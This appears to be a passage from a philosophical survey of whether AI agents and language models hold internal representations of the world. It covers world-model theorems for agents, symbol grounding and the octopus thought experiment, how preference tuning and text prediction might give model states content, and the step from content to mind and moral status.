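This is much better evidence of a model than a fixed response to each state, but Richens and colleagues point out that it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. Their procedure recovers the model from the agent's choices, not from its activations. An agent could consist of an enormous list of the right action for every goal and every history. A researcher could calculate the door's probability from this list, even if no entry stands for that probability and the agent never calculates anything. In Harding's terms, the proof shows that the system carries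 the information, but not how the system stores or uses it.

The procedure avoids Newman's objection because the researcher's goals already specify which state is which. But this assumes that the agent's goals are about the door, so the proof can't explain what makes them so.

### Extensions and limits from 2026

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed two of these assumptions by extending the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random and can't always tell which state they are in. The failure rate must now be below a half, because an agent that always chose at random between two goals would reveal nothing about its environment.

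Cifuentes also found that simpler goals are enough if the agent doesn't act at random. The robot should try to open the door three times in a row (a 34% chance) rather than fail once (30%), but it should try to fail once rather than open the door four times in a row (24%). Those two choices alone show that the chance of opening the door on a single try is between 68% and 72%.

The result holds even for an agent that can't tell any of the states apart. Such an agent can move at random until it reaches the door, so it needs knowledge only to choose a goal at the start. Cifuentes points out that the result depends on defining the goals by the actual state of the world. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, a perfect agent need not know about the world behind its observations. This is close to the distality problem, since an agent that only has to make its camera show an open door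 may have learned about camera images and not about doors. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to reach its goals quickly, because moving at random would no longer be good enough.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether any realistic agent is competent at every goal. They prove that an imperfect agent that chooses its actions from the current state and its goal will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore test one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. If the agent passes, one can infer the transition's probability from its choices more precisely than the earlier theorem could guarantee. For transitions where the agent fails, they show that one can construct a false model of the world in which its poor choices would count as good ones, so behaviour alone doesn't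 reveal which model it has.

One experiment used a maze with 625 positions. A key and a door were at points where the agent had passed the test, and a pen and paper were at points where it had failed. The agent took a nearly ideal route to fetch the key and open the door, but it often went in loops when it had to write on the paper. The taxi network may also have had an accurate model of only part of its environment. A practical drawback of the test is that the researcher needs a good estimate of the true probability beforehand.

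### Doorstops and detectives

Biologists and roboticists have built many simple agents that seem to work without a model of their environment. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) try to reconcile these cases with the claim that every good regulator has a model. They call an agent a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable situations that it and its environment never leave once they are in it. An observer can list the states of the environment that may accompany each internal state of the agent within this set, and treat each list as what the agent believes when it is in that internal state. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change sensibly, in that after each action and sensory input, the new list includes every possibility that couldn't be ruled out given the old list, the action and the input.

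This applies to all good regulators, even a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its single "belief", that the situation is acceptable, never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept that the doorstop's model is trivial and may not be worth taking seriously.

They also emphasise that the observer decides what counts as the agent, what its goal is, and which set of situations to use. Another observer could attribute different beliefs to the same system. The patterns that make an interpretation possible are real, but the content is derived because it depends on an interpreter. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that a regulator has representations of its own.

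### Scrambling an agent's codes

Suppose five rooms stand in a row, and a robot has to reach a charger in room 4. The robot can't see which room it is in. It starts with the correct code for its room and updates the code whenever its wheels register a move to the next room, even if someone has pushed it. The original codes run from 1 to 5 in order. An engineer then replaces them with 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4, and rewires the parts of the robot that read and update them.

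| Room | Original code | Original code after a move right | New code | New code after a move right | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | go right |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | go right |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | go right |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 | stop |
| 5 | 5 | – | 4 | – | go left |

Virgo and colleagues describe an agent by a function r, which turns its internal state into an action, and a function u, which updates the state after an input i. If π is the rule that turns old codes into new ones, the rewired functions are:

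r′(π(x)) = r(x)

u′(π(x), i) = π(u(x, i))

The first equation means the robot makes the same choice with the new code as with the old one. The second means the codes still match after the next move, and so after every later one. The rewiring therefore never changes the robot's behaviour.

It does change the distances between the codes. The codes for rooms 1 and 5, at opposite ends of the row, go from four apart to one apart, while the codes for neighboring rooms 2 and 3 go from one apart to four apart. Across all ten pairs of rooms, the correlation between distances in the row and distances between codes falls from 1 to −0.5.

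The rewiring preserves the pattern of transitions between codes. Moving right used to take the robot through codes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and now takes it through 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4. In both cases, a move to the right changes one code into another exactly when the room for the second code is immediately to the right of the room for the first. By the reasoning behind the Myhill–Nerode theorem, any robot that makes the same choices as this one after every possible series of moves must preserve this pattern, although it may use several codes for one room.

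That requirement arises because the robot can't see where it is. If each room had a number on the wall, the robot could respond to the number and would not need to store its position. The theorem of Richens and colleagues implies that one could work out from an agent's choices, taken together, how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. It doesn't imply that the agent's internal codes follow one another as states of the world do, because it assumes that the agent always knows the current state.

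No proof from behaviour alone can require more than this, because the robot would pass and fail the same tests with either set of codes. So for agents with sufficiently varied abilities, the proofs do require a kind of structural correspondence between what the agent would choose and what leads to what in the world. They don't require first-order resemblance, or even that distances in activation space match distances or similarities in the world.

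The example also counts against the view that a state gets its content from its position relative to other states. The new code for room 3 has the same causes and effects in the robot as the old one, and if it is wrong, the robot misses the charger in the same way. It is therefore natural to conclude that the new code still represents room 3. Churchland could reply that the robot now represents the rooms differently, but that difference would not explain any of the robot's behavior.

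### Too many situations to memorise

None of these proofs covers how much an agent has to store or how it could learn from limited experience. Poldrack argues from limits on storage and experience that any system that behaves intelligently must contain states that reflect the structure of the world. His example is a grey photograph of his cat in a hat, with about 1.5 million pixels. Each pixel can have 256 shades, so the number of possible pictures of this size has about 3.7 million digits. A system that learned the right label for each picture separately could never see more than a tiny fraction of them, and what it learned about one would not help with the next.

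Image networks can work with only tens of millions of weights because they assume that many pictures can be treated alike, such as pictures of the same cat from slightly different camera positions. Poldrack argues that these assumptions help only as far as they fit the world, and that even a fruit fly, with about 5,600 light-sensitive cells, has too many possible inputs to do without them.

This rules out the enormous list that the theorem of Richens and colleagues allows. It also favors the robot's original codes, because they let the robot update its position by adding or subtracting 1. Scrambled codes generally require a list of every move, just as the air vent with scrambled strips needed a list of every pair of temperatures.

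Poldrack argues persuasively against pure memorisation, but doesn't show that every useful assumption is a representation. Designers often connect each unit in an early layer to only a small patch of the picture, which suits a world where neighbouring points usually belong together. That wiring is the same for every picture, so it can't by itself represent anything about a particular one. A system can also save memory by using rules of thumb that work in most cases, as the Othello network partly does, and Poldrack accepts that animals may learn some habits without a model. Limits on memory and experience therefore make orderly internal maps more likely in capable networks, but not inevitable.

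## Text-only language models: is an indirect causal link enough? 2020 to 2026

An orderly internal map in a text-only model could be a map of the world or of how people write about the world. The model's only input from Warsaw, for example, is text that people wrote, so any causal link that makes its internal states about Warsaw has to run through those people.

### The dictionary and the octopus

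In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined a learner who knows no language and has to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition consists of more Chinese words, so the learner could look up words forever without finding out that one of them stands for horses. Harnad thought the AI programs of the time were in the same position. Programmers could interpret a program's symbols as being about horses, but the program only had rules for turning some shapes into others. The symbol grounding problem was his name for the question of how symbols could have content that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

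Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in 2020, using a thought experiment. Two English speakers, stranded on neighbouring islands, send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it breaks the cable and answers one castaway with whatever the other would probably have sent. It replies sensibly to messages about coconuts, although it can't connect the signal for "coconut" with coconuts. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning, which they defined as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate.

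They also expected the octopus to give itself away if a castaway asked for something new, such as instructions for building a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so they consider a version in which the castaways never notice the switch. The only question left is whether the octopus's flawless replies would be about coconuts, and intuition is a weak guide to the answer. As Williams notes, the story is most convincing to someone who already assumes that causal or informational links are the only source of content about the world.

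### Why reference is the relation in question

In the final version of their paper, published in February 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can have underived content about the world without a camera or a body. They begin by separating five things that researchers call grounding:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word "dog" with |
|---|---|
| Referential | dogs |
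| Sensorimotor | stored sights and sounds of dogs |
| Relational | other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | a shared understanding between two speakers |
| Epistemic | a database of facts about dogs |

Only referential grounding connects a representation directly to the thing it is about. The other four kinds connect it to further representations, which need content of their own. Harnad proposed linking symbols to sensory states, some of which keep the shapes that objects project onto the senses. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that the sensory states then need grounding too. If those states are about dogs because they resemble dogs, the resemblance grounds them. They make an exception only for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences people make with them.

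This is a good reason not to treat a camera as the solution, but it leaves the main question open, because a text-only model still needs some relation to dogs to represent them. Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the same two conditions to text-only models as to robots: a causal link and a suitable history of selection or learning.

### The causal chain through human writers

Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think and talk about it because they learned about it from others. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, a language model is one more link in this kind of chain. People perceive and act on the world and write about it, and the model learns from what they write. Even word order carries information about the order of events, because people tend to report events in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici".

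Williams sees a significant obstacle to this proposal. People often write about things that are absent, past, future, imaginary or merely possible, so a word is poor evidence that its referent is present. Suppose a coconut is near the writer in 10% of the sentences that mention coconuts and in 2% of sentences overall. A nearby coconut is then five times as probable when the word appears, so a state that occurs exactly when the word does has about 2.3 bits of pointwise mutual information with a nearby coconut. If one sentence in 10,000 contains the word, the same state has 13.3 bits with the word itself. On this measure, the state represents the word "coconut" rather than the fruit. This is the distality problem again, since coconuts can affect the model only through words.

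The causal link from the world through text to the model is more reliable for lasting facts than for whether something is nearby. Writers call Warsaw the capital of Poland because it is the capital. If Kraków had been the capital for the past century, they would have written that instead, and the model would have learned it. So the model's tendency to associate Poland's capital with Warsaw carries information about Poland. It also carries information about what people write, and judged by probabilities alone, it is more strongly linked to the writing, because the writing is the nearer cause.

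The uranium comparison is also imperfect because, unlike the model, someone who has never seen uranium has seen metals, held heavy things and felt heat, and can use these experiences to understand what others say about it. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the model's complete dependence on other people's reports is a substantial difference from the biological case. But they regard the causal link as the easy part of their argument, because almost everything carries information about its causes. The harder part is showing that training gives the model's states the function of carrying information about the world.

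### Fine-tuning for accuracy

After a language model has learned to predict text, companies usually train it further. In preference tuning, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those they chose. In one common method, direct preference optimisation, the program compares the model's current probabilities p with its original probabilities p₀. If raters prefer answer A to answer B, training increases:

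log₂(p(A) / p₀(A)) − log₂(p(B) / p₀(B))

Suppose the question is about the capital of Australia, and the model originally gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.4 and "Sydney" 0.5. The raters choose "Canberra". If training changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.1, the quantity rises from 0 to about 3.3.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that when raters judge answers by their accuracy, a model's success depends on facts about the world as well as on which words usually follow which. Training preserves the internal states that help the model give true answers because those states carry information about the relevant facts. This gives the states a function they can fail to perform, so a model that sometimes invents facts can still have states that represent the world. The argument covers only the subjects on which raters emphasised accuracy.

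But the formula doesn't specify which city is the capital. If the raters believed it was Sydney, the same method would make the model more likely to answer "Sydney". If raters are right about 95% of the facts they judge, the truth of an answer explains their choice in at most 95% of cases, while their opinion explains it in all of them. Shea's test favors the most direct explanation of success, so it suggests the content "people would judge this true". Similarly, labels train an image network to predict what people would call a ferret.

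The reasoning that solved the frog's distality problem was that the frog benefits from the food, the more distant cause, and not from the food's image on its retina. In preference tuning, the reward comes from the nearer cause, the rater's opinion, so the same reasoning counts against content about capitals.

A defender could reply that parents also correct children based on their own beliefs, and a child who learns "dog" this way still thinks about dogs. This is a fair reply to the claim that feedback from people can never ground content. But the child also meets dogs, which can bite or run away whatever the parents believe. A text-only model would need something similar, such as raters who check each answer against a measurement, or an automatic test of whether its program runs. Where raters rely on what they already believe, the argument establishes content about people's judgments, which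 would still go beyond patterns in text.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that fine-tuning is too marginal a procedure to determine whether a model's states have content, since models are already impressive before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that content and ability are separate, because simple animals have states with content and a system can produce impressive outputs without any. The answer is sound, but it has the surprising consequence that two networks with identical weights can differ in content. They imagine a "Swamp LLM", a network whose random starting weights happen to equal those of a fully trained model. It would give the same answers as the trained model, yet on their view none of its states would have content. If a network trained only to predict text ended up with those weights by luck, its states would have whatever content text prediction can provide,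 but none that depends on preference tuning.

Anyone who rejected that verdict about Swampman will reject it here too. Landau and Keren use the case to ask whether content needs a particular kind of origin, or whether learning, design and a state's role in the system can also provide it. The problem hardly arises in practice. A downloaded copy of a trained model has weights that exist because of the training, so it shares the original's history.

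### Learning about the world by predicting text

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that training on text prediction alone may sometimes be enough. This training reduces a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual next word. If that probability was 1/8, the loss is log₂ 8, or 3 bits, and an ideal code based on the model would also need 3 bits to record the word. So a model that predicts text better can also compress it better.

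The most efficient way to compress a large body of text may be to keep track of what produced it. Suppose there are 200 countries and 1,000 ways to ask for a country's capital. A model that memorised each question separately would need 200,000 entries, while one that stored the 200 capitals and learned the 1,000 forms of question would need only 1,200. Training should therefore favour the second model.

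This is a good argument against pure memorisation, but it doesn't establish what the 200 entries are about. They could pair Poland with its capital, or the word "Poland" with the word "Warsaw", and there would be 200 of them either way. Training also wouldn't correct a widely repeated falsehood, since, as Williams points out, text prediction does not discourage an untrue continuation when it is the most likely one.

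Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example is the Othello network, which developed states for the squares of the board because they helped it predict legal moves. The example avoids the problem with word pairs, since transcripts don't record who holds each square. But the best network learned from random games generated by a computer, so there were no physical boards for its states to represent. They could represent positions in an abstract game, so the example shows that a model can represent more than the sequence of symbols it receives, but it is weaker evidence that a model can represent coconuts. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit the argument to certain domains, because most writing has neither the fixed rules nor the clear standard of success of a game.

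They add that a model can adapt to a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. If the task concerns the world, such as matching colour names to numerical codes, the model may temporarily favour states that track the relevant facts. This is the most speculative part of the argument. Nothing in the prompt rewards the model for answering correctly, so it is unclear why those states would acquire a new function.

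### Williams's route through structure

Williams asks whether structural correspondence could give a text-only model content about the world, and sets aside whether an indirect causal link could. Researchers have found correspondences with colours, cities and dates, but these are not enough, because they may be by-products of a correspondence with text.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) shows how that could happen. It traces the circles, curves and maps inside language models to one regularity, which is that words for times or places occur together more or less often depending on how far apart the times or places are. The seasons make a simple illustration. Suppose that people mention each season with itself, with its neighbours and with its opposite in these proportions:

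| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 10 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Spring | 6 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Summer | 2 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Autumn | 6 | 2 | 6 | 10 |

Subtracting the average, 6, from each number leaves (4, 0, −4, 0) in the row for winter and (0, 4, 0, −4) in the row for spring. In every row the third number is the negative of the first, and the fourth is the negative of the second, so the first two numbers are enough to describe each season. Winter is at (4, 0), spring at (0, 4), summer at (−4, 0) and autumn at (0, −4). The seasons lie on a circle in the right order, although the calculation used only counts of words.

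The paper proves its results for simple models of word meaning and finds that the predictions also hold for a range of larger models. The geometry persists even when the counts are considerably disturbed. This explains how the structure of time and space could reach a model through text, which supports the case for an indirect causal chain. But it also means finding a circle of months or a map of cities in a model doesn't show that the model represents anything beyond the use of words.

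*World Properties without World Models* (2026) turns this concern into a test. Researchers first try to predict the property, such as a city's location, without using the language model. They use averages of word vectors, which are lists of numbers that reflect how words occur together. Places in the same country share a language, a currency and institutions, so word associations alone contain a good deal of information about where a city is. Language models do better than this baseline, but the extra accuracy isn't clear evidence of a model of the world, because the averages ignore word order and so probably understate the information that relations among words can provide.

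According to Williams, a correspondence can ground content only if the model exploits it, and exploitation has two conditions. The first, causal sensitivity, means that later processing responds to the relation among the internal states. Neurons may differ slightly in colour, and one could map their shades onto something in the world, but presumably nothing in the brain responds to the shades. The second, success relevance, means that the system does better at its tasks the more closely the internal relation matches the relation in the world. Distances among patterns in a frog's brain might match distances among asteroids in another galaxy, but this match wouldn't help the frog catch prey.

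The vector that changed "Poland" to "Warsaw" is some evidence of causal sensitivity. Success relevance is harder to establish because it depends on what the model's task is. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that few people hear about it at first. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name Poland's capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write, because most people still write "Warsaw".

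Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, Williams uses the model's training to decide between these tasks. Text prediction stabilises a disposition to produce probable words, while feedback from people who judge meaning can stabilise a disposition to give true answers. But in the Kraków example, if a company retrained its model during the weeks when few people knew about the move, the raters would reward "Warsaw". So although Williams replaces the causal link with a structural one, the connection with the truth still depends on what raters know.

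### An experiment that would separate the world from words

A model trained only to predict text might still represent the world as a step towards its predictions. To continue a passage by someone with a poor knowledge of geography, it could start from the true capital and then work out the likely mistake. Or it could rely on associations between words throughout. Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish these possibilities, using countries for which facts and associations probably differ. Writers may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, for example, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. The experiment would work as follows:

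1. Find a layer in which later processing responds to the relation between the states for countries and those for cities.
2. Change the activations so that this relation matches the actual capitals more closely, and measure the model's performance.
3. Restore the original activations, then change them so that the relation matches the word associations more closely, and measure performance again.
4. Compare the two gains. The correspondence that the model exploits should be the one that helps more.

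Performance has to mean success at the task the model was trained for. If a model has only learned to predict text, researchers should measure how probable its answers are in human writing. If it was fine-tuned for accuracy, they should count its true answers.

If later layers name whichever city the activations point to, moving the model's internal state for Australia towards Canberra will produce more true answers in any model. The result for a fine-tuned model would then be due almost entirely to the decision to count true answers. The experiment would be more informative with a model trained only on text prediction, because the measure would then favour word associations. If matching the real capitals still helped more, that would be good evidence that the model uses a representation of the world.

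No one appears to have published the full experiment. The closest attempt is Chen and colleagues' study of GPT-Neo, which varied only the match with real geography. Williams notes that Chen and colleagues also scored the model on real geography, although it had only learned to predict text.

### Critics of the whole approach

Cojocariu (2026) argues in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* that functional theories became credible as accounts of animals that had no language and that evolution selected for feeding and fleeing. The paper argues that these theories lose their explanatory power when researchers apply them to systems that training selects for adequate language. In Cojocariu's view, a language model is connected with the world only through its raters.

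The point about borrowing is the strongest part of the case, and it agrees with the difficulty about raters' beliefs. But it doesn't show that such a connection could never count, since much of what people know also reaches them through others, and a model could receive feedback that depends on facts rather than opinions. Cojocariu also argues that no test of language alone could distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently powerful mastery of language. That seems right about conversations with a model. Experiments that change its internal states provide another kind of evidence, but they can't settle the matter for someone who thinks grounding requires an organism to experience a world that matters to it.

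In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, Wolfgang Stegemann rejects any explanation of meaning in terms of causes and functions. He argues that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that a more complex mechanism would be no different in principle. Some philosophers go further, holding that only conscious states, or states suitably connected with them, have underived content. On that view, no fact about training could show that a language model's states are about anything unless the model were conscious.

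The view that all content is connected with consciousness is worth taking seriously because conscious experience seems to present a world, whatever the experience's history. But the view makes much of psychology and neuroscience hard to understand. Researchers explain visual illusions by supposing that neurons early in the visual system represent edges, and few researchers think those neurons are conscious. Someone who holds the view has to reinterpret such explanations or explain how the neurons' content depends on a conscious person. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept that thermometers understand nothing, because their claim is about content, not understanding.

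Egan, in *Content is pragmatic*, makes content less important than either side assumes. She argues that Shea's theory arrives at one definite content only by considering what is useful to the people giving the explanation. She thinks explanations in cognitive science don't strictly need content, although it helps researchers in various ways. On her view, one could describe the Polish case completely by giving the language model's calculations, its training and the facts about Poland. Calling a certain state "the representation of Warsaw" would be a helpful gloss on that description.

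The gloss view fits the uncertain cases well. Nothing inside the model changes when Poland moves its capital, and people who agree on all the details can still disagree about whether its answer is a mistake. The view is less convincing where one description makes better predictions than another. If matching the real capitals improved a text predictor more than matching word associations did, that difference would exist regardless of what researchers found helpful. Wu (2026) also points out in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that even if people supply the content, something has to make a physical system suitable for that kind of interpretation, and the gloss view doesn't explain what does.

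Wu distinguishes statistical encodings, which a network might have, from a richer kind of representation. A statistical encoding compresses regularities in data, and later processing responds to its position among other encodings. With the richer kind, later processing responds to what the state is about, and a mismatch counts as a failure because of how the system itself is organised. Wu argues that it is unclear whether language models have moved from the first to the second, and that existing theories can't explain how any system first does so, because each assumes at some point that the system already represents. The distinction is useful, but the requirement for the richer kind, like Mamak and Miłkowski's standard, excludes a frog that never notices its mistake.

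The disagreement may also be partly about words. According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary of their paper, Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue that AI researchers' concept of representation differs from those in cognitive science and scientific modelling in what it implies about content, the possibility of misrepresentation, and use. Landau and Keren describe how "representation", an engineering term for encodings that help a model learn, gradually comes to be used to mean mental representation. Baker and colleagues, who come from several of these fields, say that even they may not share a single concept.

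If Poth and Schuster are right, an engineer who reports that a model "represents" cities hasn't contradicted a philosopher who denies it, because they use the word differently. Researchers can still test whether networks also meet the philosopher's conditions for representation, as Harding proposed.

### A word's reference and a state's content

Much of the disagreement about the octopus comes from confusing the meaning of a message with the content of an internal state. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. When he said "elm", he still referred to elms, because some people in his community could tell them apart. The word's reference didn't depend on anything in his head that distinguished the two trees.

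Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied this idea to language models in 2024. They argued that the text a model receives has a history of people using "elm" to refer to elms, and that this history may be enough for the word to refer to elms when the model produces it. If so, the octopus's messages could be about coconuts even if none of its internal states were.

The word "uranium" on a photocopied page refers to uranium, but no part of the photocopier has content about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a language model isn't like a photocopier, because it produces new sentences whose meaning no particular author gave them. Their meaning then needs another source, but that could be the community's rules for combining words. A new sentence about uranium can therefore have a meaning in English even if the system that produced it has no internal state about uranium.

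So the uranium comparison supports a conclusion about words better than one about internal states. What a state represents still depends on information, use and function. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a model's outputs get their meaning from its internal states, so users who didn't know what those states represented could misunderstand an output. On the community view, the word "elm" refers to elms whatever the state that produced it represents. The two accounts could assign different contents to the same answer, one belonging to the public sentence and the other to the state that produced it.

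### Tools, memory and unfamiliar contents

Many AI systems now connect a language model to search engines, stored notes, other programs and sometimes machines. As with SayCan, it isn't obvious which part has content. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different parts may acquire content through different histories.

Suppose a system built on a language model reads an online thermometer every hour, writes the temperature in a file, and later uses the file to decide whether to warn a farmer about frost. The model's weights stay the same, and its knowledge of the word "frost" came from human writers. But the number in the file depends on today's temperature more directly, without passing through anyone's report. The number's function still depends on how the system came to use it. If the system learned from whether its warnings were right, the file would be a good candidate for a vehicle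 with underived content about the temperature. If engineers wrote all the rules for using the file, its content would be derived from their intentions.

Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, argues against looking for a single vehicle or format, since a network may contain many. Some states might be detectors and others parts of a map, and the two might be linked to the world in different ways.

The contents may also be alien to people, like the hidden patterns that image networks detect. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this is possible because a model's training, pressures and standards of success are unlike those of any animal. For example, a text predictor might have a state for a mixture of Poland, its football team and the style in which newspapers cover both, but no state for Poland alone. That mixture could be excellent for predicting words. A researcher who tested the state only on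 sentences about geography would call it a representation of Poland, and would find the mistake only by testing sentences that vary the parts of the mixture separately.

Causal theories don't require a model to share human concepts, so alien content would not count against them. But it would make labels unreliable, because researchers could choose the wrong human word for a state even if a theory established that the state is about something in the world.

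### From content to a mind

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, discusses representation separately from attitudes, reasoning, agency and consciousness. We can conclude very little about the others from representation alone, since a neuron that represents an edge doesn't believe there is an edge.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet key conditions from informational, causal, structural and functional theories of representation. But they think that having a mind in the everyday sense, with beliefs, desires and intentions, also requires robust dispositions to act. For example, a person who wants milk and believes that the shop is closed will go somewhere else in many different circumstances. Goldstein and Levinstein find some evidence of such dispositions, particularly when models play strategic games, but consider it inconclusive. Someone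 could therefore agree that language models have internal representations but deny that ChatGPT believes anything.

Agency may also require a system's states to fit together coherently. Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, observes that theories like his own assign content to states one at a time, so they do not guarantee this coherence. Some other theories do, because they attribute beliefs and goals to a system only when those beliefs and goals make sense of its behaviour as a whole. Shea argues that theories like his need to add a coherence requirement when they explain agency.

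His example, in a summary of the paper from April 2026, is someone at a buffet who wants both to eat and to keep the respect of friends. An agent has to balance these goals in a fairly stable way. If it stuffed itself one minute and sacrificed food for its reputation the next, each choice would undo the other. Coherence is a matter of degree, and people often lack it, so this requirement doesn't rule out language models. But a model could have thousands of states with content about the world and still pursue one aim in one conversation and the opposite aim in the next.

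The step to moral status is even larger. People who think that a being's interests matter morally usually appeal to its capacity to suffer or to its own desires and aims. Having a state about coconuts doesn't give a model either of these. If content alone were enough, an industrial controller that had learned to represent a furnace's temperature would have moral status too. Content could still be relevant indirectly, because a desire has to be for something, but we would need separate evidence that the model has desires or can feel anything.
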